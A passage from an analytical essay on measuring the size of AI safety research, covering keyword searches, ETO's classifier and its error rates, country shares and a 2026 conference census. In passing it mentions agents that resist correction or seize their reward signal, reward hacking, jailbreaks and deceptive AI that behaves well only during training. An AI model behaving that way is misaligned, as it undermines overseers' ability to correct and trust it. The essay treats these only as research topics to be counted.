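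Setting a minimum number of occurrences keeps small and new topics off the map. If the minimum is ten, a term that appears in nine abstracts is left out, however important those nine papers are. Topics without a settled vocabulary are more likely to be missed. If eight papers use "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it), eight others use "interruptibility" and eight more use "off switch", the map will show none of the three terms, although all 24 papers deal with much the same problem. Users can merge synonyms by hand, but only the ones they think of.

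A term's absence from a map therefore doesn't show that researchers neglect the topic.

### One query for each topic

In 2020, Juric and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the field with keywords. They divided AI safety into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and wrote 13 queries, nearly all for particular topics such as interpretability, fairness or reward hacking (when an AI system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted). They ran the queries on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020 and kept papers from 1985 to 2019.

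They adjusted each Scopus query until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. They call this share purity, which is the same as precision. The procedure did not measure recall, and tuning a query for precision alone tends to make it narrower. They also dropped topics that had no clean query, such as verifiability, so a topic's inclusion depended partly on whether its researchers used distinctive words.

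Juric and colleagues found that research had increased significantly since 2015, with interpretability and explainability contributing most to the growth. AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility remained small research areas.

The growth in interpretability is believable, but the sizes of the topics aren't comparable, because some queries were much stricter than others. For adversarial robustness, a paper only had to contain "adversarial examples". For distributional shift, it had to contain "distributional shift", "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety". A paper that used "distribution shift" and "machine learning" throughout would lack two of the required phrases. Some of the difference in size between a large topic and an "emerging" one must come from how strict the queries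 were.

The labels can also be misleading. The query for AI ethics included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI", so a paper on human extinction could count towards the growth of AI ethics.

The common keywords suggest that the search reached well beyond what most people would call AI safety. "Decision trees" appeared 1,017 times, "fuzzy systems" 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. One likely reason is that all the queries except the one for privacy covered every field of the record, which in Scopus includes reference lists and journal names. A paper on an "interpretable" fuzzy controller could match the interpretability query because it cited an article in a journal with "artificial intelligence" in its name. Whether such a paper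 counts as a mistake depends on the definition, since a fuzzy controller that people can understand is an interpretable AI system.

Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries could overestimate or underestimate the size of the field and that they did not read all the papers. They give no total number of papers, so readers cannot use their results to calculate the share about safety.

### Searching for the label itself

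In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) used a much simpler query. They searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, which comes close to counting papers purely by label. They analysed 608 documents from 1995 to 20 June 2025. The article appeared in October 2025 in a journal from the Malaysian university UiTM.

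The label has spread quickly. There were 38 documents in 2020, 86 in 2023, 198 in 2024 and 120 in the first half of 2025. The last five years account for 82 percent of the total. These counts are not adjusted for the growth of AI research as a whole.

A search for two phrases will miss most research on safety topics. The 608 documents include 17 from the proceedings of NeurIPS and 8 from Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, the series that publishes ICML. The 2026 census, which counted papers by topic, found 2,328 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The two counts differ in definitions and coverage, but a gap this large suggests that only a small minority of safety papers at these conferences use either phrase in the fields that Azmi's team searched.

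The query also shaped the list of keywords. The most frequent was "AI safety", the phrase used to select the papers, with 223 occurrences, followed by "artificial intelligence" with 166 and "reinforcement learning" with 66. The list counts "reinforcement learnings" separately, with 38 occurrences, and has both "machine learning" and "machine-learning". It also includes "article", which is a type of document. Azmi and colleagues describe cleaning the keywords, but the cleaning missed some variants. They mapped only keywords that occurred at least five times, so a rarer topic split between variants could be missing from the map.

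False matches also remained. One of the 20 most cited documents reviews ways of estimating the charge and condition of aircraft batteries. Scopus ignores most punctuation, so the query may have matched "safe" at the end of one phrase and "AI" at the start of the next. Another presents the "Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI", or SAFE-AI. It would qualify under a broad definition of AI safety, but the query probably found it only because of the acronym.

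In such a small corpus, one person can change the rankings. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wrote 25 of the 608 documents. Louisville and Oxford tie for first place among institutions with 25 documents each, and Louisville's engineering school is listed separately with 16. Yampolskiy presumably wrote much of the work counted under both Louisville entries.

The country figures may reflect differences in vocabulary as much as differences in research. American authors contributed to 37 percent of the documents and Chinese authors to 8 percent. In CSET's cluster on adversarial neural networks, the American share was nearly the same, at 36 percent, but the Chinese share was 24 percent. Chinese researchers may work on the same problems without calling the work "AI safety". This is only a guess, because the two studies cover different years and databases, but it is a reason for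 caution when comparing countries by searching for an English label.

### Three word stems and 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, took the opposite approach, searching broadly and then screening the results by hand. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that contained an AI term, such as "artificial intelligence" or "reinforcement learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also had to contain at least one word related to the design, deployment, operation or removal of an AI system.

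The search produced 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. Snowball sampling from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", added 117. The two authors screened titles and abstracts, then read the full texts. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers that applied only to one narrow domain. They kept 383, or 14 percent of the 2,783.

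The figure of 2,666 papers is strangely low. The last condition removes almost nothing, because nearly every machine learning abstract contains "model", "system" or "data", and any of these words satisfies it. Toner and Acharya's AI clusters held about 1.9 million papers, more than 700 for every paper this search returned. Surely more than one AI paper in 700 has a word like "robust" or "safety" in its abstract. The search probably had a further limit that isn't described, which could have shaped the sample as much as the query did.

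Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the terms in titles and abstracts with a minimum frequency of ten and found four clusters:

- The largest concerned people and society, with terms related to trust, accountability and safety assurance.
- A second covered safe reinforcement learning, chiefly the control of agents under constraints in uncertain environments.
- A third covered supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Its main concerns were accuracy, noise, outliers and generalisation to new data.
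- The last covered adversarial attacks and defences.

Some labels on this map are puzzling, such as "food safety", "pharmacovigilance" (the monitoring of medicines for side effects) and "smart grid". Each should appear in at least ten of the selected papers, yet the third exclusion rule should have removed most papers on such specific applications. Perhaps the map includes papers that the screening later rejected. If so, the four clusters describe the search results rather than the 383 selected papers.

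The two authors also read the papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed:

| Risk type | Count | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% | Wrong labels in training data, corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% | Opaque models, hidden privacy violations |
| System misspecification | 66 | 13.9% | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
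| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% | Goals that conflict with human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 11.4% | Agents that break constraints while learning |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | 10.3% | Altered inputs, poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | 9.9% | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% | Agents that resist correction or seize their own reward signal |

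The counts add up to 475, so some papers must appear under more than one risk. The percentages are shares of those 475 entries. As a share of the 383 papers, noise and outliers would be 29 percent and undesirable behaviour 5 percent. The columns of the yearly chart rise from 12 in 2015 to 117 in 2023 and add up to 441, which is also more than the number of papers in the review.

The review assigns each paper to one method category, so the counts by method add up to 383. Applied algorithms was the most common category, with 115 papers, followed by simulated agents with 86. Philosophical work had 15 papers, and tests of physical systems in the real world had only 7.

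The review later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the published version, gives the same total of 383 papers and the same closing date. It describes all of them as peer-reviewed, whereas the preprint describes them as "primarily peer-reviewed", since snowball sampling brought in some influential preprints.

### Words with other meanings

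"Safe", "robust" and "align" are ordinary words in many sciences. The table shows whether the wide query of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh and the two-phrase query of Azmi and colleagues would retrieve each of five typical papers. The first four papers are invented, and the fifth is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and his co-authors.

| Paper | Wide query | Two phrases | AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
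| Machine learning forecasts of crop yields, with results "robust to outliers" | Found | Missed | No |
| Machine learning to align protein sequences or brain scans | Found | Missed | No |
| Machine learning to predict a drug's safety from patient records | Found | Missed | Probably not |
| Machine learning for driving safety, tested in fog | Found | Missed | It depends |
| "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" | Missed | Missed | Yes, by most broad definitions |

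A human reader can quickly reject papers about robust statistics and the alignment of proteins or images, because neither topic concerns an AI system's goals. In statistics, a "robust" method is one whose results a few extreme values don't change much. Aligning proteins or images means lining up their matching parts.

"Safety" is a harder search term because it can refer either to making AI safe or to using AI to make something else safe. A system that warns a tired driver to take a break uses AI to make driving safer, while a study of whether a self-driving car fails to see pedestrians in fog is about the safety of the AI itself. Both abstracts would probably contain "driving", "safety" and "machine learning", so the reader has to work out which system might cause the harm. Even then, the rule against narrow applications could exclude the fog study because it is only about cars, even though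 it is a study of robustness.

The last row shows the opposite error. The abstract by Goodfellow and his co-authors contains "machine learning" but no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the wide query would not return it. Snowball sampling could still find it because later work cites it heavily, but would be unlikely to find an obscure paper with the same vocabulary. The query "adversarial examples", which Juric and colleagues used, would return both. Searching for one topic at a time has this advantage, but only if the searcher knows the topics in advance.

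### How "robust\*" favours robustness

In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 206 of the 475 entries (43 percent) fall under noise and outliers, adversarial attacks or non-stationary distributions, all of which are robustness problems. Adding unsafe exploration, which Toner and Acharya also put under robustness, brings the share to 55 percent. But one of the three stems in the query was "robust\*", and the query had no equivalent stem for interpretability, such as "interpretab\*" or "explain\*".

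A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Imagine a field with 1,000 papers on robustness and 1,000 on interpretability. Nine in ten robustness abstracts contain one of the three stems, but only two in ten interpretability abstracts do. The search returns 900 papers of the first kind and 200 of the second, so robustness seems to make up 82 percent of the field when the true figure is 50 percent:

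$$\frac{900}{900 + 200} \approx 82\%$$

If the search also returned 5,000 irrelevant papers and the screeners removed exactly those, robustness would still make up 82 percent of the remaining papers, because the search did not return the 800 missing interpretability papers. Adding 117 interpretability papers by snowball sampling would only lower that share to 74 percent.

Screening corrected part of the problem in the real review. It removed 86 percent of the candidates, presumably including many that used "robust" in its statistical sense. The second exclusion rule, which required a stated need for safe AI, should have been especially useful here. Still, the largest category includes papers on poor classification performance and on learning from noisy labels, and much of machine learning aims to improve classification. It must often have been hard to decide whether such a paper expressed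 a need for safe AI.

The query's vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason that undesirable behaviour had only 20 entries. The query also included "align\*" and "safe\*", so papers on AI alignment in Scopus and Web of Science had a fair chance of matching. The 11 works that started the snowball sampling leaned towards alignment too, with papers on AI debate and on learning goals from behaviour. I think where such work appears matters more, since much of it never enters either database.

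Someone could test this finding by recording which search stems each of the 383 papers matched, removing those that matched only "robust\*", and counting the risks again. If noise and outliers were still the most common risks, the finding would be much stronger. Repeating the search with "interpretab\*" and "explain\*" would also test whether the finding depends on the choice of stems. Until someone does this, the review is good evidence that a lot of peer-reviewed research deals with robustness, but weak evidence about robustness's share of the field.

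CSET's cluster study put robustness at 40 percent. It covered only three topics, and its seed terms were also rich in robustness vocabulary, so the two studies may agree because they share a bias.

### Work outside the databases

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed the search for their review on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Scopus data from Azmi and colleagues contain 608 documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in their records. More than half of these (318) date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, after the review's search ended.

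The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, as it acknowledges. This probably affected some topics far more than others. Researchers on noisy labels usually publish in journals and at conferences, whereas work on agents that resist correction has often appeared on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum or as a preprint. The low count for undesirable behaviour is consistent with this. The omission matters for the review's argument that AI safety is much wider than existential risk, because discussion of existential risk is most common in the missing sources.

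Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later expanded their corpus in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, adding papers, including preprints, from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers and extending the collection to 9 July 2025. Their safety corpus grew from 383 papers to 1,780. Some of the increase comes from the later date, but papers from the 35 sources were also included based on their authors and institutions, even if they lacked search terms such as "robust". Papers from elsewhere still had to contain the search terms.

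## Applying a written definition with a trained classifier

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could apply their exclusion rules by hand because they had only 2,783 papers to sort. ETO wanted to sort more than a million AI articles, too many for a team to read, so its staff wrote a definition of AI safety research, applied it by hand to 2,806 articles, and trained a classifier to imitate their decisions. The results appear in ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard of publication figures, and are the source of the 2 percent estimate that people now cite in policy debates.

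### The definition

ETO's definition covers research "focused on" making AI systems perform their "intended functions" with "minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Each quoted phrase has its own rules. The definition mentions real-world use because good laboratory results may not carry over.

The definition uses the OECD's wording for "AI systems", which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The wording includes systems whose models people built by hand rather than through machine learning, so the fuzzy systems that Juric and colleagues found in their search would count.

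"Focused on" means that safety must be the article's main subject and that the connection to safe deployment must be direct. A short impact assessment in an otherwise irrelevant article isn't enough. An article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values, or on specific ways they might violate those values, probably has a direct enough connection, but one arguing that developers should favour utilitarian ethics because it is theoretically superior probably doesn't.

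"Intended function" is difficult to apply because authors often don't say what a system is for. Unless there is evidence otherwise, annotators assume that a system isn't meant to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, they can assume that a credit-scoring system's designers don't want it to discriminate illegally by race. Such discrimination is therefore a failure of the system, so research on bias counts as safety research. The rule is less helpful when the owner's intentions are known and harmful. A method that made a propaganda generator more reliable would help it perform its intended function, and the definition's wording doesn't clearly exclude such work.

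"Minimal adverse side effects" covers only effects that result directly from the actions of a deployed system. An article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government would not count. The same limit would presumably exclude most research on gradual job losses. Misuse is harder to classify. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the explanation results directly from the system's actions, but any attack also depends on what a person does next.

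### What the rules include and exclude

ETO adds a list of topics that ordinarily count:

- robustness, including adversarial inputs, noisy data and distribution shift;
- explainability;
- reward specification, which deals with goals that designers have stated badly or not at all;
- alignment with human values and intentions;
- undesired bias in AI systems or their data;
- monitoring and control;
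- testing and verification in the settings where people use the systems;
- measures outside the system that affect its performance or side effects, such as governance, user training and better development practices.

The list also includes AI systems that can interact or coordinate effectively with people, which could cover much of the human-robot interaction research that Toner and Acharya considered borderline. According to Semafor, the researchers deliberately chose a definition that goes beyond existential risk.

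Many of the excluded topics are close neighbours of included ones:

| Subject | Usually in | Usually out |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ways to make a system follow a specific idea of fairness | Arguments about what fairness is |
| Policy | Governance measures that affect a system's performance or side effects | Most public policy research, including work on incentives to build safer AI |
| Data | Bias in training data | Responsible data production that doesn't affect the system's behaviour; most privacy-preserving machine learning |
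| Security | Attacks on AI systems | AI for preventing crime or detecting intruders |
| The field itself | Reviews of the safety strengths and weaknesses of AI techniques | Research agendas, polls of researchers, bibliometric studies |

The security row excludes work that uses AI to make something else safer, which addresses the ambiguity that caused problems for keyword searches. The last row would exclude Toner and Acharya's brief. The policy row excludes AI policy research, so the Almanac's total will be too low for anyone who considers that research part of AI safety.

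Some rules only make inclusion less likely. They apply to articles that stress better benchmark scores as evidence of their value, and to articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. The benchmark rule is a poor fit for robustness research, which often uses standard tests to show that a defence works. If an article's subject or its relevance to AI is unclear, annotators should leave it out.

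### Four hard cases

The first three verdicts below are inferences from the written rules, which cover only the last case directly. ETO's Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex is a public dataset that adds labels, including one for AI safety, to records in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Anyone can use it to check how the classifier treated a particular paper, though the classifier can misapply the definition.

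"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses several topics on the included list, such as reward specification and distribution shift. But its main purpose is to set out problems for other researchers to solve, so it looks like a research agenda, which the rules exclude if read strictly. An annotator could still include it as a review because it also surveys earlier work. The classifier would probably mark it as safety research either way, because its title contains the field's name and its abstract uses much of the field's vocabulary. The Almanac's total may therefore include one of the field's best-known papers despite the rules.

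A paper on gender bias in hiring software almost certainly counts as AI safety research. The definition lists undesired bias, and annotators can assume that employers don't want software that unlawfully rejects women. Gender bias was also a theme among the notable clusters of safety research that ETO highlighted in 2024. The definition would exclude a similar paper that used AI to find bias in human recruiters' decisions, because that problem exists independently of AI, or one that argued about which idea of fairness employers ought to adopt, because that is normative theory.

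A conceptual paper on deceptive AI is a borderline case. It might argue, for example, that a system could learn to behave well during training and pursue other goals after release. This argument is about alignment and concerns the gap between laboratory and real-world behaviour that motivates the definition. But the paper contains no experiment or method, and the rules make abstract contributions less likely to qualify. It would probably qualify if it described a specific way deception could arise, but probably not if it mainly proposed a definition of deception.

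ETO gives the example of an article about a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, that improves accuracy in general. This article probably wouldn't count as AI safety research, even though accuracy has some relevance to robustness. An article about accuracy on noisy or maliciously altered inputs would count. Many training methods improve accuracy on both ordinary and noisy inputs, so the decision may depend on which result the authors emphasise in the abstract.

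### From annotations to a classifier

The 2,806 articles that ETO's staff annotated came from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories connected to safety. The staff read only titles and abstracts. Other CSET researchers, working from the same definition, independently annotated 256 of the articles and agreed with the staff on 75 percent of them.

The team used weak supervision to avoid annotating thousands more articles by hand. In weak supervision, people write simple rules, called labelling functions, that each label some articles and skip the rest. The labels are "weak" because each rule is often wrong, but a computer can apply all the rules to thousands of articles in moments.

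To take an invented example, one function might label an article as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might label it as unrelated if the abstract contains "intrusion detection". An article about using adversarial examples to fool an AI intrusion detector would receive both labels, so the method needs a way to combine them.

The team built the classifier as follows:

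1. They added 15,000 unannotated AI articles to the 2,806 annotated ones and divided the collection into a development set (15 percent), a validation set (15 percent) and a training set (70 percent).
2. They wrote labelling functions and tested them on the development set, keeping those with a precision of at least 74 percent. Of the final 83 functions, 69 looked for words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or publication year. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording.
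3. They used software called Snorkel Flow to combine the functions' labels into one weak label per article. On the development set, the functions covered 99 percent of articles, with an average of 5.3 labels each, and they conflicted on 10.5 percent.
4. They trained a logistic regression model on the weak labels.
5. They compared the model's decisions with the staff's annotations in the validation set.
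6. They ran the model on the English-language AI articles in ETO's whole corpus.

Logistic regression estimates the probability that an article is about safety from a weighted sum of its features:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

The features $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are numbers that describe the article, and training sets the weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and the constant $b$. The trained model can find articles that the labelling functions would miss. For example, if articles containing "adversarial example" also tend to contain "perturbation", the model can learn to treat "perturbation" as a sign of safety research.

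An article must first pass a separate classifier for AI research. A legal or philosophical article about AI safety will be missing from the Almanac if that classifier doesn't label it as AI research, however clearly it fits the safety definition.

### How accurate the classifier is

ETO reports that the finished classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent on the validation set. The 74 percent threshold applied to individual labelling functions, not to the classifier.

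If the annotated articles were split in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set held only about 420 of them, which would give precision and recall each a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points.

The documentation also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The score was 76.3 percent for safety articles, and the average of the scores for safety and non-safety articles was 82.5 percent, so the non-safety score must have been 88.7 percent. From these figures one can work out $s$, the proportion of safety articles in the validation set. The classifier missed $0.202s$ of all the articles, wrongly marked $0.294s$ and correctly rejected $1 - 1.294s$, which gives

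$$\frac{2(1 - 1.294s)}{2(1 - 1.294s) + 0.496s} = 0.887 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.31$$

About 31 percent of the validation articles were safety research, and the classifier agreed with the annotators on about 85 percent of all the articles, more often than the second group of human annotators did. The two samples may have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that uncertainty about the definition matters at least as much as the model's errors.

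By the same calculation, the classifier wrongly marked about 13 percent of the non-safety articles in the sample as safety research. It must have made this mistake less often across all AI research, because otherwise it would have marked at least 13 percent of AI articles as safety research, and the Almanac's share is about 2 percent. Most AI articles must be easier to reject than those in the sample, probably because the team had selected articles that might be about safety.

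The published precision may not hold for the Almanac. The classifier marked about 30,000 of some 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. If it wrongly marked 1 percent of the non-safety articles, about 12,000 of the 30,000 would be mistakes, but at 0.2 percent, only about 2,400 would be. Using the published precision in a correction formula could therefore mislead. Annotating a random sample of the marked articles would be a better check.

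The method may also distort comparisons over time. Some labelling functions used the publication year, so if they favoured recent articles, part of the measured growth could come from the method. The safety classifier may also miss newer vocabulary such as "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules), which would tend to hide growth. The classifier dates from the Almanac's launch in May 2023, and the documentation's log of major changes lists no later revision, so the team chose its examples and keywords before most research on chatbots existed.

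### Three editions of the figures

The Almanac has published safety figures for three overlapping six-year periods. ETO summarised the first in 2024 and the second in 2025, and its current data cover the third. *Top-cited* articles are the 10 percent with the most citations in each publication year.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (implied) |
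| Growth from first to last year | 315% | 312% | US 66%, China 365% |
| Share of AI research | 2% | 2% | About 3% (implied) |
| Citations per article | 33 | 28 | US 48.1, China 35.5 |
| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% | Germany 5%, UK 4% |
| Top-cited articles with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
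| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The 11,829 American safety articles made up 21 percent of the world's safety research, which implies a world total of about 56,000. ETO's country figures for all AI research imply a total of about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3 percent.

The apparent rise from 2 to 3 percent is partly due to rounding. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts total AI research at about 1.2 million articles for 2017 to 2022, and 30,000 is 2.5 percent of that. The second edition's share is harder to reconcile with its total. Its 45,000 articles would be less than 2.5 percent of AI research only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023, almost as many as in the larger current edition. The second edition's true share may have been closer to 3 percent.

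A six-year average also hides change within the period. Safety research grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, while AI research grew by 121 percent. Safety's share in a single year must therefore have nearly doubled over those five years:

$$\frac{4.15}{2.21} \approx 1.9$$

Citations per safety article fell from 33 to 28 between the first two editions, while the average for all AI articles stayed at 16. The fall may reflect newer articles rather than a loss of influence. The second edition contained many articles from 2023, which had little time to be cited, and ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* warns that citation data for recent years are probably incomplete.

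Safety research still seems to attract more citations than other AI research. In the current data, nine countries are in the top ten for both safety and AI as a whole, and in all nine, safety articles average more citations than AI articles overall. Safety articles by American authors average 48.1 citations, compared with 33.9 for their AI articles in general. Because the difference appears within each country, it can't come only from the large American role in safety research.

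The definition is also broad enough that research on the reliability of driving systems can count in full. In the current figures, Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts, has 93 safety articles and ranks among the top ten companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Safety reports that AI companies publish only on their own websites are unlikely to be in the corpus.

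### Why the American share fell

Part of the fall from 40 to 21 percent is probably real. The current edition treats every year the same way, and it shows American output of safety articles growing by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. Chinese output grew by 365 percent and Indian output by 1,481 percent, and output more than doubled in each of the other seven leading countries. If each country grew at a steady rate, the American share of the ten countries' combined count fell from about 48 percent in 2019 to about 30 percent in 2024. The American share of all AI research also fell between the first edition and the current one, but only from 18 to 14 percent.

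But changes in the data must also have played a part. In the second edition, 30 percent of the 45,000 articles were American, or about 13,500. The current edition has only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a year in which American researchers published more. If the data hadn't changed, the number should have gone up.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes made in 2025. A new system for linking authors' affiliations to organisations and countries added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but it also lowered some publication counts by correcting earlier errors. Removing Web of Science, one of the six databases that the corpus had used according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, reduced the corpus by about 7 percent. The loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it should have reduced the American publication count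 much more than the American share.

A rough calculation can separate these effects. If American output grew steadily at the current edition's rate, it was about 1,400 articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024. On the old data, moving the period forward by one year should then have raised the American count from 13,500 to about 14,600. With the lost 7 percent restored, the world total would have been about 60,000 and the American share 24 percent. By this estimate, faster growth elsewhere explains about six points of the fall from 30 to 21 percent, and revised data explain the other three.

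Missing affiliations make that estimate uncertain. An article with no recorded country still counts towards the world total, according to ETO, so gaps in the records lower every country's share. Even if no article had authors in more than one of the ten leading countries, those countries would account for only 57 percent of safety articles, compared with 70 percent of all AI articles. Researchers elsewhere are unlikely to have written all of the remaining 43 percent, so many of these articles probably have no recorded country.

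The gaps may also be growing. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined 13.5 million journal articles in OpenAlex, one of the Almanac's sources. In the September 2025 data, 95 percent of articles from 2023 named an author's institution, but coverage fell sharply from 2024 and was 61 percent for 2025. Jahn attributed the decline to publishers, especially Elsevier, not passing on affiliations and to technical problems at OpenAlex. It is unclear how much this affected the Almanac, because it has other sources and much safety research appears at conferences rather than in journals.

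If affiliations were missing equally often for all countries, the ratio between two countries' shares would not change. The American share of safety research was 3.3 times the Chinese share in the first edition, 2.5 times in the second and about 1.75 times in the current one. Missing affiliations could explain this fall only if they had become much more common for American articles than for Chinese ones.

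The earlier drop, from 40 to 30 percent, is harder to explain because it came before the 2025 changes. Between the first two editions, the world total rose by about 15,000 articles and the American count by only about 1,500. If new research explained the whole drop, the American share would have had to collapse in 2023 alone. More likely, some of the drop came from older articles that the first edition had missed. ETO keeps adding articles from past years and warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so the second edition probably added many articles from 2021 and 2022.

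A remark in the second edition also suggests that the older figures had changed. ETO wrote that among top-cited articles, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors since its previous analysis. Yet the published American share had fallen from 58 to 44 percent, while the European share had risen from 15 to 17 percent. The remark may be a mistake, or ETO may have compared the new figures with recalculated old ones. If ETO did recalculate them, the published 40 percent may have been too high, and the true decline since then would be smaller than 19 points.

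## Counting research on advanced AI and catastrophic risk

ETO's definition covers bias in hiring software and faults in driving systems, so its 2 percent figure doesn't measure how much research concerns AI that might cause a catastrophe. The 2026 census of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS comes closer because it separates safety research on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) from work on fairness and ordinary reliability. Other groups have tried to count papers by motive or counted those from particular organisations.

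### A census of three conferences

The team behind the census collected the 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted for their main programmes since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, processed each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers frontier AI and misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
- ethics and fairness;
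- general capabilities.

The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class. It then assigned each of them to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
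| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row already has more safety papers than all of 2025, even without NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the 8.3 percent much.

The share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but this figure is based on only nine papers in 2019. If the model had marked five more papers that year, the growth would be 16-fold. The share has risen more than fivefold since 2023, and this figure is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, allowing about a year for research and peer review.

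Nine is also a surprisingly small number for 2019. Toner and Acharya's largest cluster held 4,406 papers, nearly all about adversarial examples, and research on that subject had been growing rapidly since about 2017. The three conferences must have accepted far more than nine such papers in 2019. The model presumably put most of them under reliability, since an image classifier that mislabels an adversarial example is neither frontier AI nor misaligned.

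A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon would be much more likely to count. So some of the rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent probably comes from robustness researchers who switched from image classifiers to language models. They may have been doing much the same kind of work before, when it fell outside the census's definition of safety.

### Labels without a human check

The census's announcement does not report precision, recall, or any comparison with human labels, whereas ETO tested its classifier against its staff's annotations. The census team revised its instructions to the model until the results seemed fair by its own criteria. It also published the instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so outsiders can check individual decisions.

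The model marked nine papers from 2019, so it wrongly marked at most 0.3 percent of that year's papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it marked in 2026 would be mistakes. But the rate may have risen, because far more papers in 2026 are about language models, and an ordinary paper on making a chatbot follow instructions looks much more like safety research than a 2019 paper on image recognition does.

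There is no similar limit on the number of safety papers the model missed. It put 53,466 papers in the other three classes. If only 1 percent of those belonged in the safety class, it missed about 535, and the true total would be nearly a quarter higher, assuming the papers it did mark were correct. A few people could estimate this error by labelling a random sample of about a thousand of these papers without seeing the model's labels.

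### The 17 subdomains

The counts below cover all eight years, but more than 90 percent of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly reflect recent research. The descriptions give the usual meanings of the terms.

| Subdomain | Usual subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The inner workings of models | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to act as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
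| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Protections such as filters and refusals | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks people find hard to judge | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
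| Monitoring | Watching for bad behaviour while a system runs | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | AI that misleads people, perhaps about its goals | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how goal-directed systems reason | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do | 9 | 0.4% |
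| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models made to misbehave so that people can study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | AI and biological threats | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 | 0.1% |

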